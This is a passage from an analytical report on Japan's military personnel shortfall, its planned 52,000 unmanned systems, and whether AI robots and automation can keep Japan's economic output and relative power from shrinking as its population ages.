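The next plan is much larger. In August 2026 the ministry requested 8.9 trillion yen for fiscal 2027, and officials expected the amount to rise significantly once the government adopted its new security plans, according to ABC News' *Japan to beef up its defense with drones, AI and missiles* (2026). In September, people familiar with a draft of the new five-year programme said it set a target of about 52,000 unmanned systems, according to Japan Today's *Japan mulls 52,000 unmanned systems target in 5-year defense buildup*. About 50,000 would be aircraft, including 10,000 for long-range attacks on land targets, 7,500 for surveillance and 1,300 for use against ships. The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV (2026) reported that the draft also includes about 200 submersibles that can lay mines and fire long-range missiles.

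That would be roughly one unmanned system for every four people now serving. Many would be one-way weapons, closer to ammunition than to aircraft, so they would not need 52,000 crews. For the same reason, the number of drones is a poor guide to how many soldiers they replace.

### Ten thousand fewer posts in the ground force

The ministry has also stopped expecting to fill every post. It has drafted a plan to cut the ground force's authorised strength by 10,000 over ten years, to 139,000, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Cut GSDF Personnel by 10,000 in 10 Years* (2026). As of 5 December 2026, the government intended to include the cut in the revised security documents, which it planned to approve later that month.

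The cut would remove only about half of the posts that are empty today:

| Ground force | Posts | People serving | Empty posts | Staffing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 149,000 | 129,000 | 20,000 | 86.5% |
| After the cut, with the same number of people | 139,000 | 129,000 | 10,000 | 93% |
| After the cut, if the force shrinks as projected to 2035 | 139,000 | 106,000 | 33,000 | 76% |

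The last row applies the projected decline of the whole SDF to the ground force, which may shrink more or less than the other branches. It suggests a cut of 10,000 is small compared with the losses the ministry projects. Unless recruitment improves, the ground force could end up with more empty posts than it has now.

The plan saves personnel by merging headquarters as well as by using AI. The ministry would reorganise the five regional armies and move staff from command posts to front-line units. Lianhe Zaobao reports that it is considering merging the Eastern and Northeastern armies within five years. Defence minister Shinjiro Koizumi also wants to remove barriers between the three branches, and he links this to the difficulty of finding enough people, according to Xinhua's *Japan's defense chief eyes reforms to break down barriers among SDF branches* (2026). Merging headquarters could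 free staff sooner than technology still in development. But local governments may resist closures, because bases support local economies and serve as shelters in disasters.

### Where machines save people

Ships offer the clearest savings in personnel. The highly automated Mogami-class frigate, which entered service in 2022, has a crew of about 90, while the similar-sized Asagiri-class destroyers of the 1980s need about 220. Replacing an Asagiri with a Mogami therefore frees about 130 people, but replacing one of the smaller Abukuma class, with a crew of about 120, frees only 30. Even if 12 new frigates each freed 130 people, the total would be about 1,600, compared with a projected loss of 40,000 across the SDF by 2035.

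Drones could also reduce the number of people needed for patrol flights. The navy's P-1 patrol aircraft carries 11 people, while a pilot and a sensor operator on the ground can fly the MQ-9B SeaGuardian, a long-endurance drone. With eight-hour shifts, a full day of surveillance would take six drone operators, compared with 33 people on three P-1 flights. These figures leave out maintenance crews. The P-1 can also attack submarines, so the drone can take over only part of its work.

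Guarding bases takes a lot of people, and much of the work is routine. The air force must guard about 70 bases and smaller installations around the clock. Sato cites an American estimate that AI image analysis could cut visual monitoring work by up to 75%. Guards would still have to decide whether an alarm was real and respond to it, so the number of guards would fall by less.

Drones could eventually reduce the number of people Japan needs for air defence. Japanese fighters took off 595 times in fiscal 2025 to meet approaching foreign aircraft, mostly Chinese and Russian. China increasingly sends drones, which Japan meets with crewed fighters. Sato thinks unmanned aircraft could take on some of these flights, but the drone that Japan is developing to fly beside its next fighter is not due until about 2035.

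### Where they don't

A drone still needs people to maintain it, run its communications and analyse what it records. Sato expects drones that accompany fighters to increase the need for data and communications staff. The SDF would have to train people for these skilled jobs, but most of its empty posts are in the lowest ranks. Automated ships and base surveillance suit the shortage better, because they can reduce the number of junior sailors and guards needed.

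Critics who say equipment can't substitute for people have a good case when a job combines several tasks. Naval News' *Naval Programs in Japan's Record 2022 Defense Budget* explains that ship-based drones would complement but not completely replace the navy's crewed helicopters, because the helicopters also hunt submarines and carry people and supplies. On land, drones can greatly increase an invader's losses, but soldiers still have to hold an island and evacuate its residents. Disaster relief, one of the SDF's most visible jobs, often needs many people to search buildings, clear roads and carry survivors.

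Japan's policy on autonomous weapons also limits how much labour drones can save. The government has told the United Nations that it does not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons, and ministry guidelines from 2025 rule out research and development on lethal weapons that operate without human involvement. Japan supports weapons with some autonomy as long as people remain involved, partly because such weapons save labour. The amount saved will depend on how many drones one person can supervise. The 2022 programme aimed to improve the SDF's ability to operate several at once, but a small attack drone steered by video needs its operator's full attention.

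### Fewer posts or better pay?

Sato makes the most detailed case for a smaller force. He suggests cutting the air force's posts from about 47,000 to 45,000 over ten years, while making five changes:

- use drones in place of a planned increase of about 30 crewed fighters;
- simplify the command structure and give routine analysis to AI;
- train people to do several jobs;
- guard bases with robots, cameras and sensors;
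- use simulators to reduce the number of training aircraft.

The cut would raise the air force's staffing rate from 90.6% to about 95% without adding anyone. That would ease the strain only if the work shrank too, and Sato doesn't estimate how many people each change would free. He chose 45,000 as a midpoint between the number of posts and the number of people serving. He acknowledges that training people for several jobs has proved difficult in the United States, where some commanders worry that it dilutes skills.

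But a lawmaker in the ruling Liberal Democratic Party who specialises in security told Japanese media that a low staffing rate alone is no reason to cut posts, and that the government should fill them by improving pay and conditions, according to Lianhe Zaobao. A senior defence official said that under-strength units keep going only because their members are overworked. Cutting empty posts would raise the staffing rate without reducing that workload.

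The fiscal 2025 results give the lawmaker some support, and the SDF still has people it could recruit. Women made up about 9% of those serving in March 2025, though they now account for 17.3% of recruits. The SDF opened its last restricted posts to women in July 2025. If women made up 30% of recruits and the number of men stayed the same, the SDF would gain about 2,000 more people a year. But higher pay can't increase the number of young people in Japan. Beyond a certain point, the SDF would be taking workers from care homes, builders and other employers that are also short of staff.

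Chinese analysts quoted in People's Daily Online's *Japan's reported target of 52,000 unmanned systems raises questions* (2026) doubt that Japan can pay for the drones, and a CCTV commentator says the long-range models show an intention to attack. Both outlets belong to the Chinese state, which has an interest in opposing Japanese rearmament, but the question about money is reasonable. According to Japan Today, senior Japanese officials have said that defence spending could rise from 43 trillion yen in the current five-year plan to between 70 and 80 trillion in the next. The draft gives AI and unmanned systems about 7 trillion of that, six times the current amount but about a tenth of the total. Missiles, air defence and stockpiles for a long war would each cost more.

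## Can automation preserve Japan's economic weight?

Automation could help Japan keep its total output from shrinking, but it probably can't preserve Japan's share of the world economy. For total output to stay level until 2040, output per working-age person has to rise by about 1.1% a year, slightly less than it did in the two decades before the pandemic. Keeping Japan's share of a world economy growing by 3% a year would require annual growth of more than 4% in output per working-age person. Even 10 million robots would probably provide only part of the 1.1%, and Japan would rely on China and the United States for some of the materials, chips and software.

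### The growth arithmetic

A country's output is the number of its workers multiplied by what each one produces, so for small changes:

growth of output = growth in the number of workers + growth in output per worker

The official projection has the working-age population falling from 73.6 million in 2025 to 62.1 million in 2040, or by about 1.1% a year. What each working-age person must add depends on the goal:

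| Goal, 2025 to 2040 | Growth of total output | Growth needed per working-age person |
|---|---|---|
| Keep output level | 0% a year | 1.1% a year |
| Keep pace with a rich country growing by 2% | 2% a year | 3.2% a year |
| Keep Japan's share of a world economy growing by 3% | 3% a year | 4.2% a year |

Japan has met the first goal before. *The Wealth of Working Nations* (2023), by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, Gustavo Ventura and Wen Yao, measures output per working-age adult rather than per person. On this measure, Japan grew by 31.9% between 1998 and 2019, slightly more than the United States at 29.5%. At that rate, about 1.3% a year, Japan's total output would keep growing very slowly until 2040.

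However, most of the gain in output per working-age adult came from more people working. Employment rose by about 3% over those two decades while the working-age population fell by about 14%. Output per worker grew by only about 0.5% a year, partly because many of the new workers were part-time. Despite the strong growth per working-age adult, Japan's economy shrank relative to that of the United States. Japan's total output grew by roughly 15%, while US output grew by more than half.

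The outlook to 2040 therefore depends heavily on how many people keep working. METI expects employment to fall by only about 0.35% a year between 2022 and 2040, because it assumes that still more women and older people will take jobs. If it is right, output per worker would need to grow by only 0.35% a year to keep output level. But METI's main case has the economy growing 1.7% a year, which requires output per worker to rise by about 2% a year, four times as fast as between 1998 and 2019. Automation would have to supply much of that faster growth.

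### Testing the 10 million target

The 10 million AI robots planned for 2040 would be twice the number of industrial robots now working in factories worldwide. That number reached 5 million in 2025, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* by the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's international association. Japan had 450,500 industrial robots in 2024, according to The Robot Report.

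If Japan started in 2027, it would need to install about 710,000 robots a year, not counting replacements for worn-out ones. In 2025 it installed 36,219 industrial robots, 19% fewer than the year before, and fell behind the United States to become the third-largest market. The IFR had forecast slight growth for that year and now thinks a major recovery is unlikely in the short to medium term. China, by far the largest market, installed 354,000.

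Industrial robots are a harsh comparison because most are expensive arms that a specialist has to install, while the government's strategy also covers carts, cleaning machines and drones, some of them small and cheap. Japan buys more than 4 million new cars a year, so it could physically make or import 710,000 robots, but it is less clear whether enough employers would want them.

The roadmaps from Japan's Cabinet Secretariat show how officials expect to reach the total. In the May 2026 version, they set numerical targets for these fields:

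| Field | Robots by 2030 | Robots by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Small-batch manufacturing | 160,000 | 2.21 million |
| Logistics | 80,000 | 1.60 million |
| Retail | 70,000 | 1.53 million |
| Nursing care | no target | 700,000 |
| Civil engineering and building | 30,000 | 620,000 |
| Private security | 7,000 | 190,000 |
| Total | 347,000 | 6.85 million |

The remaining 3 million or so would have to come from fields without a published number, such as farming, restaurants and hospitals. In the fields with published numbers, almost all of the growth comes after 2030. The number of robots there would have to rise from 347,000 in 2030 to 6.85 million in 2040, or by about 35% a year. At that rate, about 1.8 million would be added in 2040 alone. Japan could therefore meet its 2030 targets and still be a long way from 10 million. The officials also calculated the targets assuming they could make full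 use of the policy resources they need.

AI-controlled robots can so far do only simple jobs, and have problems with speed and precision. On building sites, manual methods still cost less than robots. Industrial robots with motors above 80 watts generally need fences or similar protection, which makes it hard to use them among people. Some patrol robots need a remote human operator when they travel on public roads, so they save less labour than their makers hoped. METI wrote in January that earlier strategies had failed to create enough demand for manufacturers to keep production lines running, and that it saw no large domestic market yet for multi-purpose robots.

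Even if all 10 million robots arrive, their value depends on how much work each one does:

| Work done by each robot, compared with a full-time worker | Workers replaced by 10 million robots | Share of the fall in the working-age population by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 million | 9% |
| 25% | 2.5 million | 22% |
| 50% | 5 million | 43% |

If each robot did half of one person's work, Japan would gain the equivalent of about 0.5% more workers each year until 2040. If each did a tenth, the gain would be about 0.1% a year. The effect on output would be smaller if robots mostly replaced low-paid service work, or if they needed many technicians to maintain them. A warehouse robot might do more than half of a person's work, because a machine that works around the clock at a third of human speed moves as much in a day as one person in an eight-hour shift. But a robot that serves meals in a nursing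 home is idle most of the day.

Nursing care shows how demanding the targets are. To make up for the projected shortage of 570,000 carers, each of the 700,000 planned robots would have to do about 80% of a carer's job. Until about 2030 the roadmap concentrates on serving meals, cleaning rooms and recording data, and leaves lifting, bathing and toileting, which take up much of a carer's day, until later.

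### Why ageing could speed up automation

The best argument for optimism is that labour shortages give companies a reason to automate. Acemoglu and Restrepo tested this in *Demographics and Automation* (2022). They reasoned that middle-aged workers do most of the manual work in factories, so when a population ages, these workers become scarce and expensive, and robots become a better investment. They found that countries that aged faster installed more robots and developed and exported more automation technology. In an earlier paper, they found that GDP per person had not grown more slowly in countries that had aged faster since 1990.

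*Japan's Aging Society as a Technological Opportunity* (Kushida, 2024) applies a similar argument to Japan. Kenji Kushida, a researcher at the American think tank Carnegie Endowment, argues that ageing creates a huge market for labour-saving products, that labour shortages make them worth buying, and that politicians and regulators have good reason to help. The average Japanese farmer was 69.5 years old in 2021, and the average taxi driver was 60 in 2019. In many of these jobs, a machine would replace someone who is retiring rather than someone who wants to stay.

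Kushida puts as much weight on helping workers do more (augmentation) as on replacing them, and he does not think robots can simply take over elderly care. Construction machines with built-in guidance already let fairly unskilled workers do jobs that used to take years to learn. In a truck convoy, one driver could lead two or three driverless trucks that follow by sensor. Neither technology requires full autonomy, so both could spread sooner than general-purpose robots.

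He also believes this kind of work suits Japanese companies, because many of the basic technologies already exist and the main task is to deploy and improve them, which Japan has historically done better than inventing new ones. Japan often developed advanced products that the rest of the world did not adopt, such as its early mobile internet services. He expects other countries to follow Japan this time because they are ageing too.

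Automation costs are falling. METI reports that some sensors have halved in price in four years, as makers of electric and self-driving cars bought them in large numbers. New AI models may also cut the time it takes to teach a robot a task from weeks to minutes.

Still, Japan's own record fits the theory poorly. The number of factory robots per worker stopped rising just as the working-age population began to shrink, and robot installations fell sharply in 2025 despite widespread labour shortages. Kushida's claim that the technology mostly exists is convincing for inspection, transport and machine guidance, but much less so for work done with the fingers, because the government's roadmaps describe a general-purpose robot hand as currently infeasible. He also listed Japan's reluctance to accept foreign workers among the pressures to automate, but that pressure has weakened as immigration has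 grown.

### Taxes, customers and care work

Robots don't pay income tax or pension contributions, which is a problem for Japan because wages fund much of its pension and health insurance. But robots produce income, which goes to their owners, to the remaining workers as higher pay, or to customers as lower prices. The government can tax that income through profits, dividends and consumption. If automation keeps output level, total income wouldn't fall, but the government would have to collect more of its revenue from companies and shareholders, who can move their income abroad more easily than workers can.

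Robots do not replace the consumers Japan loses as its population shrinks. If total income holds up, each remaining person has more to spend, so overall demand need not fall. Demand would still shrink for goods that depend on the number of people, such as houses and school places. Companies may also prefer to build new factories in countries with growing markets, which would reduce investment in Japan, including in robots.

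The gap in productivity growth between factories and services is probably a more lasting obstacle. As factories automate, they need fewer workers for each product, so more of the workforce ends up in jobs where output per worker grows slowly. If output per worker rises 2% a year in half of the economy and not at all in the other half, average growth is about 1%. If the faster-growing part then shrinks to 40% of the economy, average growth falls to about 0.8%, even though its factories are improving as fast as before. Japan is already losing jobs in manufacturing and gaining them in care. Faster progress in service robots could reverse the effect, but Japan has had more trouble bringing these into wide use than other kinds of robots.

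The longer-term projections also give Japan a reason not to rely on machines alone. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, projected in its 2024 survey of Japan that the population would fall by 45% and employment by 52% by 2100, according to the EU-Japan Centre. To keep total output from falling, output per worker would have to rise by nearly 1% a year for more than 75 years. The OECD recommended that Japan help families have more children, employ more women and older people, and admit more foreign workers.

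Immigration can do more than higher births by 2040, although more births would matter greatly for 2100. If the foreign population kept growing by about 165,000 a year more than officially projected, as it did recently, Japan would have about 2.5 million more people than projected by 2040, most of them probably of working age. To replace 2.5 million workers, 10 million robots would each have to do a quarter of one person's job.

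### Foreign robots, materials and chips

Japan is a robot superpower only in factories. METI's figures imply that Japanese companies held only about 24% of the combined market for industrial and service robots in 2022. The government wants Japan to have more than 30% of the future market for AI robots, but it acknowledges that the country's share of industrial robots has been falling.

China is Japan's strongest competitor. Its factories have about 4.5 times as many robots as Japan's, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). Chinese manufacturers sold 195,000 industrial robots at home in 2025, more than five times the entire Japanese market, although their share of sales in China fell from 57% to 55%. Selling at this volume helps them cut costs. METI notes that the Chinese company Unitree sells a humanoid robot for $5,900. The ministry also found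 that leading American and Chinese start-ups had raised hundreds of billions of yen, compared with tens of billions at most in Japan.

An imported robot saves as much labour as a Japanese one. If Japan only wanted to keep its warehouses running, it could buy the cheapest machines, though more of the profit would go abroad. The government worries about relying on foreign suppliers for machines that will do part of the nation's work. But buying Japanese robots can slow adoption. Security companies, most of them small, already face pressure to choose expensive domestic robots on economic security grounds.

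Making the robots in Japan would not end the country's dependence on China, because the compact motors in robots and drones generally use rare-earth magnets, and Japan still buys most of its rare earths from China. In January and February 2026, China tightened controls on exports of dual-use goods to Japan. On 29 June it accused 20 Japanese organisations and companies of strengthening Japan's military and added them to its control list, which bars exports to them of dual-use goods, including rare earths. The next day Akazawa, the industry minister, said Japanese companies had already suffered from slow permits and long customs inspections.

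These controls are a greater danger to the drone programme than to robots in shops and nursing homes. China has aimed them at military suppliers, and in a war Japan would most need to replace lost drones just when China would be least likely to sell it the materials. Stockpiles, recycling and mines elsewhere can reduce the risk, but building new supply chains takes years. Japan plans to make more motors, gears and sensors at home, which would help secure the supply of finished parts but not of the raw materials in them.

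Japan depends more on the United States for AI, and even Noetra needs American chips to train its model. As an ally, the United States is less likely than China to cut off supplies, but it can still restrict exports, raise prices or serve its own buyers first. A separate Japanese industry group, the AI Robot Association, plans to release a test version of an open robot model around June 2027. The government also wants Japan to design and make more of the chips that go inside robots. A drone or robot that can run its AI on board would at least keep working if Japan lost access to a foreign company's servers.

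### Total output, output per person, or both?

Whether automation preserves Japan's economic weight also depends on how that weight is measured. Total GDP shows how much a country could spend on its armed forces, aid or research, while GDP per person better reflects living standards. The political scientist Michael Beckley argues in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that neither measures power well on its own. A large population produces a lot but also consumes a lot, so a big, poor country may have little left to use against a rival. China had a huge economy in the nineteenth century and still lost wars to Britain. Beckley therefore multiplies GDP by GDP per person to estimate a country's power.

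Suppose automation keeps Japan's output exactly level until 2040 while its population falls by about 8%, as officially projected. Compare it with a rival whose economy grows by 2% a year and whose population stays the same:

| Measure | Change in Japan, 2025 to 2040 | Change relative to the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Total GDP | none | −26% |
| GDP per person | +9% | −19% |
| GDP × GDP per person | +9% | −40% |

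If Japan's output holds steady while its population shrinks, its score on Beckley's measure rises, because output per person rises. But power is relative, and against a growing rival Japan declines more steeply on this measure than on the other two, because the rival's growth counts twice, in total output and in output per person.

Beckley's measure also works less well for an ageing country than for a young one. He uses GDP per person to allow for the cost of supporting a population. Japan's GDP per person would rise partly because the country had fewer children and young adults, while the number of people aged 65 and over grew by about 3 million. Their pensions and care would use up some of the surplus the measure appears to show.

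A more realistic aim for Japan may be to match its rivals' growth per person. If Japan's GDP per person also grew by 2% a year, its total GDP would rise by about 1.4% a year, and it would lose only 8% relative to the rival on both total GDP and Beckley's measure. Under METI's employment forecast, that would require output per worker to grow by about 1.8% a year, well above Japan's record but slightly below METI's assumption.

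For defence, total output matters most. If Japan and the rival each spend 2% of GDP on their armed forces and Japan's output stays level, its defence budget stays level too, while the rival's grows by 35%. To keep up, Japan would have to raise its share to about 2.7%, and the extra spending would compete with pensions and care. Senior officials have put defence spending over the next five years at 70 to 80 trillion yen, or about 15 trillion a year. If the economy were a tenth smaller, the same share of GDP would provide about 1.5 trillion less a year, roughly what the draft programme sets aside annually for AI and unmanned systems.

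A flat defence budget would also pay for fewer soldiers. If output per working-age person rose by 18%, enough to offset the shrinking population, civilian wages would probably rise by a similar amount, and the SDF would have to match them to recruit. The same budget would then pay for about 15% fewer people.
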